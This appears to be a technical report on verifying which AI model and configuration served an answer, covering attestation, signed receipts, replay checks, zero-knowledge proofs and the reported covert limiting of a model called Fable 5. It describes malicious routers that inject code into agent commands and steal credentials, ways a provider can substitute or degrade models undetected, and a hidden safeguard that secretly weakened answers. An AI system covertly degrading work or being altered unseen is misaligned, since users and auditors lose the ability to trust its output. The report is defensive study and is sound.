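Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted has a similar label, a green shield in its app. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing ties it to their connection. Customers need to rely on the check on their own side instead. Cohere also uses dm-verity, but the root hash on its kernel command line covers the root filesystem, which normally contains the operating system and its programs. Cohere's detailed list of measured items doesn't mention weights. The root hash would cover them if Cohere stored them in that filesystem, but Cohere doesn't say that it does.

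Venice, an AI service that offers attested models as one of several options, relies on other companies' hardware. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, August 2026) audits the service. Bednar develops a program that encrypts Venice prompts on the user's own machine. On the route he tested, a gateway run by Phala decrypts the prompt and passes it to an attested router, which sends it to a GPU machine. He verified the chain as far as the router, but the measured claims did not cover the GPU machine's serving software or the model's weights.

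He found other weaknesses too:

- The gateway compiled its own program at start-up with the help of stored files that nobody had measured. The attestation therefore identified the source code but not the exact program.
- Someone could have installed a key that gave them full control of the gateway, and the attestation wouldn't show whether anyone had.
- If the next machine failed its check, the gateway recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway.

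Phala says its own public endpoint refuses a request when this last check fails, so the problem may be limited to Venice's route. Phala also confirms in its documentation that its attestation report describes the gateway, and that its evidence about the machines behind the gateway varies by provider.

The audit is one developer's work, but amiller's registry had recorded a similar risk in May, when other models on Phala's systems started from a development image that let the operator log in remotely. Bednar still considers the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

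Bednar, posting as Juraj (2026), left the unmeasured weights off his list of problems and called them a "correctness question, not a confidentiality one". Another model would give worse answers but wouldn't leak the prompt. That is reasonable if privacy is the main concern, but the analyst cares most about correctness, because a weaker model could miss the flaw in her web service.

| Service | Are the weights attested? | Who checks the attestation | What the user sees |
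|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | Yes, by a root hash that outsiders can recompute for open models | Tinfoil's client, on the user's machine | The client connects or refuses |
| NEAR AI in Brave's Leo | Brave says so, but the check it describes covers the server software | Brave | A green label |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Cohere's list of measured items doesn't mention them | A program on the customer's side, with help from Intel or Nvidia | A green shield, for information only |
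| Venice | No, on the route Bednar tested | Software the user installs, then each machine checks the next | Depends on the software |

The analyst originally asked about GPT-6 Sol, a closed model from a frontier laboratory. The paper on confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic outlines how a provider could protect and attest such a model, but it is a design overview, not a customer service. It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory lets customers verify the identity of its closed models by attestation. An operator who needs this should ask the provider for the root hash, evidence that the measured configuration includes it, and the name of anyone outside the company who has confirmed which model the hash belongs to.

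## Signed receipts for individual answers

Attestation describes a machine, usually as it was at start-up, but an operator or an auditor investigating months later wants to know about a particular answer. Suppose the analyst's company closes a ticket because an AI review found the code sound, and an attacker later exploits a flaw the review missed. The provider can show an attestation report for its server, and the analyst can show the saved answer, but neither record shows that the server produced that answer. The provider's logs might, but Tsyrulnikov (2026) points out in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* that ordinary logs differ between systems and are often unsigned.

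A receipt is a signed record that links one request and one answer to a claimed model and system. The analyst could file it with the answer.

### What an intermediary can change

The analyst's reseller decrypts every message, so it can put another model's name on the answer, reword the text or replace a tool call. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewriting the Response Path* that users let a relay read their messages so that it can forward them, but never agree to let it change what the agent runs.

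Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought from online shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine, including one paid router, injected malicious code. Seventeen accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the team had planted, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. Two acted maliciously only under particular conditions, so an auditor who sent a limited number of test requests could have missed this.

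Even a well-meant router can be a risk if its owner configures it badly. The team ran weakly configured decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found 401 sessions already running in an autonomous mode, where nobody would have reviewed an altered command before it ran.

Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected content at 20 resellers, but this doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that 2.1% of the resellers in their sample injected code. If that were the rate among all resellers, a random sample of 20 would contain none that injected code about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also tested only resellers that accepted cards or PayPal and had an English interface, and they sent single, harmless requests, which may not trigger an attack aimed at agents with tools or credentials.

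A developer's usual checks may not reveal that a relay has altered a model's answer. Luo and colleagues used their own relay to alter a model's fixes for real bugs in Django, a web framework. The fixes failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of runs with the alterations and 10.5% without them, but the pass rate on the public tests fell by less than ten percentage points. Gao and colleagues' model equality test flagged only 54.2% of the altered runs, because the genuine model still wrote most of the text.

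### What the Attested Inference Receipt contains

The Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) is a proposal, not a standard. Tsyrulnikov, who works at Cyntrisec, submitted it as an individual Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. Version 02 is dated 5 July 2026 and expires on 6 January 2027. Cyntrisec has built a demonstration of AIR.

In this design, software inside a TEE signs one receipt after each answer. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The signature proves that the software wrote all of them, but the analyst can check only some against other evidence:

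| Field | Contents | How the analyst can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the model's files | Compare it with a hash from a source she trusts |
| Request and response hashes | Hashes of what went in and what came out | Recompute them from her saved copies |
| Nonce (optional) | The random number she sent | Compare it with her own record |
| Attestation hash | Hash of the machine's attestation report | Obtain the report and hash it |
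| Measurements | Values copied from the attestation | Compare them with the report, once she has verified it |
| Model name, version, time | Whatever the software wrote | She has no outside evidence |

Because the receipt contains hashes, the analyst can show it to an auditor without revealing her code. But a hash is poor protection for a short, predictable text. If the answer was "yes" or "no", anyone with the receipt could hash both words and see which one matches.

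### Checking a receipt in order

Tsyrulnikov specifies four steps for checking the receipt itself, and the client must stop at the first failure:

1. Check the structure. The receipt must be in the right format, name the one permitted signature algorithm and have no unsigned header fields.
2. Verify the signature, using a public key obtained separately. The client must not interpret the contents before this step, so altered data never reaches the code that reads the fields.
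3. Decode the contents. All 16 required fields must be present, with no unknown or duplicate ones.
4. Apply the client's own policy, for example that the nonce matches, the model hash is the expected one and the receipt hasn't appeared before.

The draft omits recomputing the request and response hashes from these steps and leaves it to whoever holds the text. The analyst should do it, because otherwise her reseller could pair a genuine receipt with a different answer.

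A receipt that passes these steps has a valid signature, but it may not have come from a TEE. A reseller could generate a key on an ordinary laptop, copy the measurements from a genuine machine's report, sign a receipt and give the analyst the matching public key. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, warns that a key carried inside a receipt establishes the receipt's integrity but not who issued it.

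To establish that the receipt came from known software on genuine hardware, the client has to continue:

5. Obtain the attestation report whose hash is in the receipt, and verify it through the hardware vendor's chain of signatures.
6. Check that the report contains the public key that verified the receipt, which is the key binding described earlier.
7. Compare the receipt's measurements with the report's, byte for byte.
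8. Compare the measurements with reference values, and reject debug mode and outdated firmware.

In step 7, the client must also check that the receipt includes the measurements that identify the application. On Intel's TDX, the format makes these optional, and the software that issues the receipt determines which to include. A receipt could therefore match the report on every value it lists but omit the one that would show the wrong program was running.

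The draft requires a client to record which level of checking it completed, so nobody later mistakes a valid signature for evidence about the hardware. Cyntrisec's demonstration supports the full procedure only on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, tested on a server type without a GPU. On TDX, the key binding is in a different document from the one the receipt refers to, so Tsyrulnikov counts those receipts only as signed records.

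### What a fully checked receipt leaves open

The model hash identifies files but doesn't prove that the server loaded or ran them. Proof of that depends on whether the measured software checks the weights against a commitment as it reads them.

The request and response hashes also do not prove that the response came from that request. Faulty or malicious software could hash the analyst's question and a text that the model never produced, and the signature would still be valid. The analyst again has to rely on someone having read the measured software's code.

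Version 1 also leaves out GPU attestation. Cyntrisec issued a receipt on a machine with a protected Nvidia H100, but the receipt covered only the CPU side. The draft forbids presenting such a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in protected mode.

An auditor learns less from a receipt than the analyst does. The analyst knows the receipt is fresh because it contains a nonce she chose, but an auditor who didn't see her choose it can't tell. The receipt also includes a time, but that comes from the server's own clock. A public log could add an independent date, but only for when someone submitted the receipt, and it couldn't reveal receipts the provider never submitted.

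Each receipt covers one request and one model. An answer that Fable 5 began and Opus 4.8 finished would therefore need a different receipt format or a separate receipt for each part.

### Why "production" can't be taken as proof

One required field, the security mode, contains either "production" or "evaluation". The software reports this value about itself, and the draft allows clients to use it only to reject a receipt.

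Suppose the analyst's client accepts only production answers. If it trusted the field that a server fills in on each receipt, it would reject a test server that honestly wrote "evaluation" but accept one that falsely wrote "production". The client therefore has to ignore the field and rely on the attestation. An earlier version of the token format on which AIR builds had a field for a device's security level, but the working group removed it before publication because a device's own claim about its security proves nothing.

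Similarly, nobody should treat "evaluation" as permission to take risks. The field describes the server that ran the model, and the agent's tools may reach real systems from either kind of server.

### Signatures without special hardware

A provider could sign its answers without using a TEE, but Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced such protection between its models and its customers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes adding a signature to the response formats that providers already use. The signature covers hashes of the request and the complete response, including the model field, so a reseller couldn't change the model's name unnoticed.

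AEX chains the pieces of a streamed answer together. In a simplified version, the provider starts with the value 4, which stands for the request, and for each piece multiplies the value by 3 and adds the piece's number. Pieces 5, 8 and 2 give 17, 59 and 179, and the provider signs 179 at the end. If the reseller removed the second piece, which might contain a warning, the client would get 53 instead of 179 and reject the answer. If the reseller cut the answer short, the final signature would be missing.

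Honest resellers also change responses, for example by converting formats. AEX lets them sign a statement of each change, so the client can trace the text it received back to the provider's original. The statement doesn't prove that a change was reasonable, so the client still has to decide which resellers to trust to make changes.

Luo and colleagues' system, sign-c, signs less, so that harmless reformatting doesn't invalidate the signature. It puts a signing gateway on the provider's side and a small checking program on the user's machine. The gateway signs the tool calls and the reason the answer ended, together with a hash of the request. It converts them to a standard form before signing, so the signature stays valid if spacing or field order changes. In tests, the checking program rejected every altered response and none of the 694 genuine ones. Signing, checking and encryption added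 about 3 milliseconds to a median response time of 17.8 seconds. The tests didn't cover streams that a relay had reassembled or responses converted between providers' formats.

The signature in sign-c doesn't cover the answer's prose, so it would protect the analyst against an altered command but not against a false sentence saying that her code looks sound. The signature also omits what Luo and colleagues call identity fields, so it isn't designed to prove which model answered.

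A reseller could delete a signature and claim that the provider doesn't sign. The client therefore has to know in advance that the provider signs and which key it uses. Luo and colleagues suggest getting this information directly from the provider's website or building it into the client. The reseller can then only forward the genuine tool calls or refuse service, and the analyst would notice a refusal.

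None of this exposes a provider that signs a false model name. Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran or rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider. I think provider signatures are still worth adopting first, because they need no new hardware and would stop resellers from altering answers unnoticed.

If the provider won't sign, the reseller could run its router in a trusted execution environment. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* describes one such router, AEGIS, in which 851 lines of attested code handle the readable messages and pass them on unchanged. The analyst's client checks this code before sending anything, and the provider doesn't have to change anything. AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request. Like a provider's signature, it relies on the provider being honest.

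### Proofs of a web session

Web-session proofs such as TLSNotary also work without the provider's cooperation. They let a user prove to someone else what a website sent her. A recording of an ordinary TLS session can't do this, because both ends share the session keys and the user could have written the server's half herself. In TLSNotary, a second party, often called a notary, holds part of the keys. The user's software and the notary jointly carry out the client's side of the encryption, so the user can't forge the server's messages and the notary can't read them. The notary can then sign a commitment to the session, and the user can later reveal parts of it while hiding others, such as her API key.

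If the analyst connected directly to OpenAI, she could use this to convince an auditor that OpenAI's server sent a particular answer and model name. The auditor would have to trust that the analyst and the notary hadn't colluded. The analyst would learn nothing new, since TLS had already identified the server to her.

If she uses a reseller, a proof of her own session would show only what the reseller sent. To prove what OpenAI sent, the reseller would have to use the protocol on its connection to OpenAI and give her the proof. The joint encryption needs far more computation and network traffic than an ordinary connection, so it is poorly suited to a coding agent that sends hundreds of long requests. It also proves only what the server sent, not whether the model name in the response is true.

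### Adding the access tier and session permissions

AIR has no field for the access tier or the session permissions. A client must reject any field the draft doesn't define, so including them would require a new version of AIR or a second document. The following design is the author's own extension and is not part of any of these proposals.

A single signer couldn't vouch for everything. OpenAI knows which tier it applied to the analyst's request, but not what her cloud key can delete. The receipt would therefore need several parts, each signed by whoever enforces the limit and all containing the same session number:

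| Part | Signer | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Provider | Nonce, request and response hashes, model requested, each model that wrote part of the answer |
| Access tier | Provider | Tier applied to this request, project, version of the safeguards |
| Session permissions | Each service the session can reach | Credential used, permitted actions, named resources, expiry time |
| Action | Service that received the command | Hash of the tool call, the decision, version of the policy applied |

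The action part would contain a hash of the tool call. Checking it against the call in the signed answer would show whether the model's command was altered before it reached the service. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar receipts that tie each agent action to the policy behind the decision. Both the agent and the enforcing service sign them.

Naming the resource would also be more useful than a "test" label. If the storage service signed the number of the account a command would affect, the analyst's client could check it against a list of production accounts before letting the agent continue.

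Valid receipts can still give a false picture if some are missing. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for billing, where an intermediary can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. In the paper's system, both parties sign each handoff, and either can send its copy to an auditor, who matches the calls the provider accepted to receipts one to one. The same method could reveal a deletion that an agent left out of its record, if the storage service kept its own copy of the receipt.

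A more serious gap is that the permissions part would cover only the credentials the client knew about. Every signed part could be correct, and the receipt could still omit a leftover key like the one in the earlier example of the deleted backups. To rule this out, the session would have to run in a sandbox that holds only the listed credentials, with an attestation of the sandbox's configuration.

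These receipts would also help an attacker choose a target, since they would show who has reduced safeguards and which keys can change production systems. The provider and the other services should encrypt the tier and permission parts for the analyst's client, so the reseller can forward them but not read them.

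## Proving or repeating the computation

A signed receipt is only as reliable as the software that issued it. Verifying an answer without trusting that software or the machine it ran on requires checking the computation. Anyone who holds the model's weights can repeat the computation and compare the results. Alternatively, the provider can supply a mathematical proof that the answer came from the weights it committed to, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

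### Why a repeated run gives different numbers

Repeating a model's computation is harder because the same input usually doesn't give exactly the same numbers. Computers round the result of each step, so doing the steps in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because in the first sum rounding removes each 0.4. Language models often run in the bf16 format, which keeps even fewer digits.

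A GPU adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and the order of addition affects rounding. That order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how the provider splits the model across GPUs, and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times on the same software, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. Special software can remove these differences if the hardware stays the same, and a verifier could then demand an exact match. But providers use many kinds of hardware, so a verifier normally has to set a tolerance.

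A single changed token also changes everything after it, so the verifier feeds the provider's whole text through the model in one pass, known as prefill, instead of generating its own answer. It then compares the numbers at each position. Prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation, so checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it.

### Comparing internal values with TOPLOC

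TOPLOC, a method from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates on the way to each token. It works as follows:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and encodes them, with their positions, in 258 bytes. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
2. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and finds the same activations.
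3. The verifier compares the two sets. A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average.

Honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents, even with different GPUs and different software for the attention step. There were at least 67 when Ong and colleagues added a hidden prompt of a few words telling the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 when another model had written the answer. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, but they had set its thresholds partly from the same measurements, so it could do worse on untested hardware.

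The method has trouble detecting small changes in precision. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model was narrow, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization. A provider can also generate the answer with a cheap model and then run the finished text through the genuine one. The activations will match, because they depend on which model processes the text, not on which model generated it.

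### Checking each choice of token with DiFR

Token-DiFR, from Karvonen and colleagues, checks how the provider chose each token. Most serving software adds a random number to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the next word in a code review could be "safe", "unsafe" or "fine", with scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 0.5. Adding the random numbers from the seed, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, gives totals of 2.1, 2.2 and 0.7, so the verifier expects "unsafe". If the provider returned "safe", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned "fine", the gap is 1.5, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest runs on hardware it accepts.

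More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With false alarms limited to 1%, the test separated a 4-bit copy from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the model's working memory of the conversation was stored at 8 bits, which is a subtler change. On one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it couldn't reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the accepted hardware included two types of GPU.

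The verifier still has to decide what counts as honest. One widely used program for running models differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit memory setting did. Karvonen and colleagues left the program out of their main honest group, but they say users have to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

A second version, Activation-DiFR, has the provider send compressed activations and detects a 4-bit copy from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it can't show which model wrote the text. But a cheating provider still has to run the genuine model over the text to produce matching activations, which removes much of the saving.

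Honest providers could also use these tests to find bugs. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### Who can repeat the computation

If the analyst's provider serves an open-weight model such as Gemma 4 31B, she can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help. She sets the temperature to 0, so the output doesn't depend on random numbers and she doesn't need a seed, then replays the answers on a copy of the model she trusts. During the test, she needs hardware that can run the model.

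She can't do this for GPT-6 Sol because the verifier needs the weights and the model's full context, including any hidden system prompt and hidden reasoning. Only OpenAI, or an auditor it trusted with all of this, could run the test.

Companies that hold the same open weights can check one another. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a personal survey of the field, describes schemes in which several providers run the same job and a referee steps in if their results differ. In some of these, the referee narrows the dispute to one step and recomputes only that. At least one participant has to be honest. In a scheme called Verde, the machines also have to round identically. The software for this slows a single GPU by 58–98%, according to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026).

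Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, instead split the work between two servers, which may both be malicious but must not collude. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner posts with the weights. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the client needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB for the model itself.

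### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed weights turn this request into this answer. A typical system has four steps:

1. **Commitment.** The provider publishes a weight commitment, in a form that later lets it prove facts about the weights without showing them.
2. **Arithmetic form.** The provider rewrites the model as a very long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Lookup tables replace functions such as exponentials.
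3. **Proof.** The provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate results and shows that they satisfy all the equations. To keep the proof short, it combines the equations into polynomials and evaluates them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so a point drawn from an enormous range will almost certainly expose a false equation. The points come from a hash of everything the provider has already committed to, so it can't adjust its results to suit them. Random masks hide the real values.
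4. **Verification.** The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer. She needs neither the weights nor a GPU.

As with a root hash, the analyst would depend on OpenAI to say which model the commitment belongs to. The commitment doesn't guarantee a large model either. Song cites work by Gong and colleagues showing that a provider can commit to a nominally large model whose weights are zeros or other values that make most of the computation trivial.

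### Proving a different model from the one served

Proof systems work with exact whole numbers, and reproducing every rounding step of floating-point arithmetic would make the list of equations much longer. Most systems therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which a weight of 0.3127 might be rounded to 313 thousandths.

The integer version rounds differently from the version that normally serves customers. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the versions can pick different ones, and the rest of the answer differs too. In SLP, a proof system from 2026, the integer model picked the same token as the floating-point model only about 85% of the time.

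A provider could serve the integer version to everyone, but according to Ong and colleagues, the conversion lowers quality and rules out the fast software that providers normally use. If the provider keeps serving the floating-point version, it will sometimes fail to prove an honest answer. Song points out that these failures would also leak information, because they depend on the model's hidden intermediate values.

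### What proofs have cost

The figures below come from Karvonen and colleagues for zkLLM and from Song for the other systems.

| System | What it proved | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass through Llama 2 13B, integer version | 986 seconds to commit, 803 seconds to prove |
| SLP (2026) | 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama 2 70B, integer version, without zero knowledge | 1,259 seconds |
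| FlashProve (2026) | A model with 400 billion parameters, integer version | About 71–93 times prefill time |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | 153 random checks on one answer from Qwen3-0.6B, as served | 570 seconds, about 103 times the time to generate the answer |

Ong and colleagues list zkLLM's 803 seconds as the time to check a proof, but dcolley also reports a proving time of under 15 minutes, which fits the table. Ong and colleagues estimated that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for one step and 18 for the other. Their estimate is probably too high, since a provider should have to commit to its weights only once and could prove many tokens in one pass.

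The last two rows measure overhead against different baselines. Prefill is faster than generating the same text, so FlashProve's overhead would be a smaller multiple of generation time than of prefill time. FlashProve also handled a model more than 600 times as large as the one in the other row.

### How FlashProve-Next proves the model as served

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next for closed models that run in ordinary floating point. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. It then serves customers normally while the software records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. After finishing an answer, the provider commits to this record and proves a random sample of the recorded operations.

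For each sampled step, the proof recalculates the output from the inputs the server used and checks that it matches the server's output to within a rounding limit for that operation. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up as they do between a floating-point model and an integer one.

By default, a passing proof shows, with overwhelming probability, only that less than half of the computational work was outside the limits and that less than half of the tokens broke the rule for choosing them. A provider could replace 49% of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, affects far more than half. Lowering both thresholds from half to 10% raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work a proof requires by about 6.6.

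The 570-second proof used 153 checks and a weaker security setting, in which the customer supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its record. It was 8 MB and took about 11 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. An earlier version with all 315 checks, run on a slower GPU, took about 1,009 times as long as generating the answer. In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, recording the data cut the server's throughput by 1–13%. Song has also proved an answer from that model, but with only six checks. These results don't show how much computation a full proof would need for a frontier model.

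In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, including a 4-bit copy, skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt. The measurements are Song's own, and several assumptions remain:

- The provider's software must stay within the published rounding limits. A default setting in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, exceeded them by up to 39 times. This doesn't help a cheating provider, but an honest one couldn't prove its answers until it changed the setting.
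- The security argument treats a hash function used inside the proof as ideal, which nobody can prove for a real one.
- Song has used a computer to check many of the theorems, but not that the working code matches them. The faster version also lacks a complete argument that its proofs reveal nothing about the weights.

Some kinds of cheating are out of scope. For instance, a provider could zero out most of the model's work on the prompt consistently from layer to layer, which Song estimates could cut that computation by about 70%. The current version also doesn't cover separate models such as safety classifiers, so the analyst couldn't use it to confirm which safeguards her access tier gives her.

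### Using a small TEE to check a GPU

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by using a TEE on the main processor to check the work of an ordinary GPU. Freivalds' algorithm makes checking a matrix multiplication much less work than doing it.

Suppose the TEE asks the GPU to multiply two matrices:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The GPU returns C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

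The TEE picks two random numbers that the GPU can't predict, say 3 and 5. It multiplies B by them and gets 45 and 61, then multiplies A by that result and gets 167 and 379. Multiplying C by 3 and 5 also gives 167 and 379, so C passes. If the GPU had returned 23 instead of 22, the first number would have been 172, and C would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the full product takes about 69 billion by the usual method.

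Earlier systems used this for image-recognition models and ran everything except the matrix multiplications in the TEE. That works badly for language models because the system has to move the attention step's tables between the GPU and the TEE, and these tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. A 6,000-token prompt produces 36 million entries for each attention head, and a model has many heads.

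*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which leaves the whole attention step on the GPU and uses the TEE only to check it. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, VeriAttn processed 6,000-token prompts 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the earlier approach. It was also about a hundred times as fast as zkLLM. These comparisons are with other verified methods, so they don't show how much slower VeriAttn is than an unprotected GPU.

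VeriAttn works with any GPU, whereas the attested systems described earlier need one with its own protected mode. It is designed to protect the computation from tampering, but not to keep the prompt or the weights secret from the GPU's owner. As with any attestation, the customer also has to trust the maker of the main processor.

### How many answers to check

At about 103 times the cost of an answer, proving everything is unrealistic for most uses. Song suggests proving at most 1% of answers, which would roughly double the provider's computing bill. If a provider substitutes another model for a share s of its answers and the customer checks k answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

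1 − (1 − s)^k

Suppose the analyst's company gets 10,000 answers a month, the provider substitutes a cheaper model for 5% of them, and she checks 60. The chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so she has a 95.4% chance of catching the provider. If each proof takes 103 times as much computing as an answer, 60 proofs add about 62% to the month's computing. If the provider substituted only 1% of the answers, she would need 299 checks for a 95% chance.

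This calculation assumes that the provider can't tell in advance which answers she will check, so the provider should commit to its record of every answer before she chooses. If it could retry until it got a convenient selection, she would need far more checks. FlashProve-Next accounts for up to 2^64 attempts, which is why its strongest setting uses 105 checks in each of three groups even though it is only meant to catch cheating on half the work.

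The calculation also assumes that each check is always right. If a check detects only half of the substituted answers, her chance of catching at least one falls to 78%. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 60 checks on an honest provider will produce at least one false alarm 45% of the time, so she should test further before accusing anyone.

If the provider substitutes only the answer about the flaw in her web service, a random sample of 60 of the 10,000 answers has a 0.6% chance of including it. She should always check the few answers that an important decision depends on, and check a random sample of the rest.

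## What a verified model identity says about behaviour

Even with proof that her provider is running exactly the weights it named, the analyst can't predict how the model will answer, because the rest of the deployment also affects its answers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that providers update these other parts on their own schedules, often without changing the model's name.

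### Same weights, different answers

| Component | What it changes | Does the hash of the weight files change? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions the model reads first | No |
| Safeguards | Which requests reach the model and which answers reach the operator | No |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of trained numbers to the weights | Only if the provider merges it into the files |
| Steering vector | Shifts the model's internal values while it runs | No |
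| Precision | How finely the software stores each number | Only if the provider converts the files before loading |
| Context handling | Which parts of a long conversation the model receives | No |
| Tools | What the model can look up or run | No |

An adapter can change a model's behaviour by training relatively few numbers. A model's weights are arranged in large grids, and one grid might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. A typical adapter keeps this grid fixed during training and trains two thin grids instead, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. The software multiplies the thin grids together and adds the product to the original grid. The thin grids hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the number in the original, and the provider can keep them in a separate file.

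A steering vector can change a model's output without changing its weights. Suppose a model's last internal values are (2, 1), and it scores "unsafe" by the first value and "safe" by the second, so it picks "unsafe". If the serving software adds (−1, 1) to these values, they become (1, 2), and the same weights now pick "safe". Real models have thousands of internal values, and researchers often find a useful vector by comparing these values on two contrasting sets of prompts.

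Safeguards alone can also change the results. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's joint *System Card* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard blocked the model and Opus 4.8 finished the task. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of ordinary programming problems, the two were almost level at 80.3% and 80%.

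### The safeguards that Fable 5's users could not see

Operators could see that fallback, but Anthropic also included a hidden safeguard when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It applied to requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph from the system card, which stated that Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but that Anthropic would limit its effectiveness through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", a family of methods that includes adapters. The card also stated that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

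Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If every organisation sent the same number of requests, the safeguard would have altered roughly 30% or more of the requests from those affected. Companies that build AI probably send far more requests than average, so the real share was probably lower.

According to the card, Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model under the safeguard, and distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, was among the cases with visible safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) incorrectly reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Punto Informatico's *Fable 5 peggiorava le risposte senza avvisare, Anthropic si scusa* incorrectly described the safeguard as a defence against distillation.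 Because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answers, the model field in the response would have been accurate, and a commitment to the original weight files could have stayed valid. A fingerprint test with harmless questions would presumably have passed too.

Objections began within hours, and some critics opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai argued that a lab worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work, but that Anthropic had kept the model for itself and hindered everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said the policy would also hold back people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

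Others objected mainly to the secrecy. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the critics' view that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell her that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that it was within Anthropic's power to use filters that notify users when triggered, and that the hidden safeguard was the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from building frontier models with Fable 5, but called the concealment a serious mistake.

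Anthropic gave way on 10 June, the day after the release, and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic kept the restriction, pointing out that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models and saying it didn't want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

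The revised system card describes the original safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It adds that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, though Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's apparent distress. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress that Anthropic measured.

### Whether a safeguard should be visible

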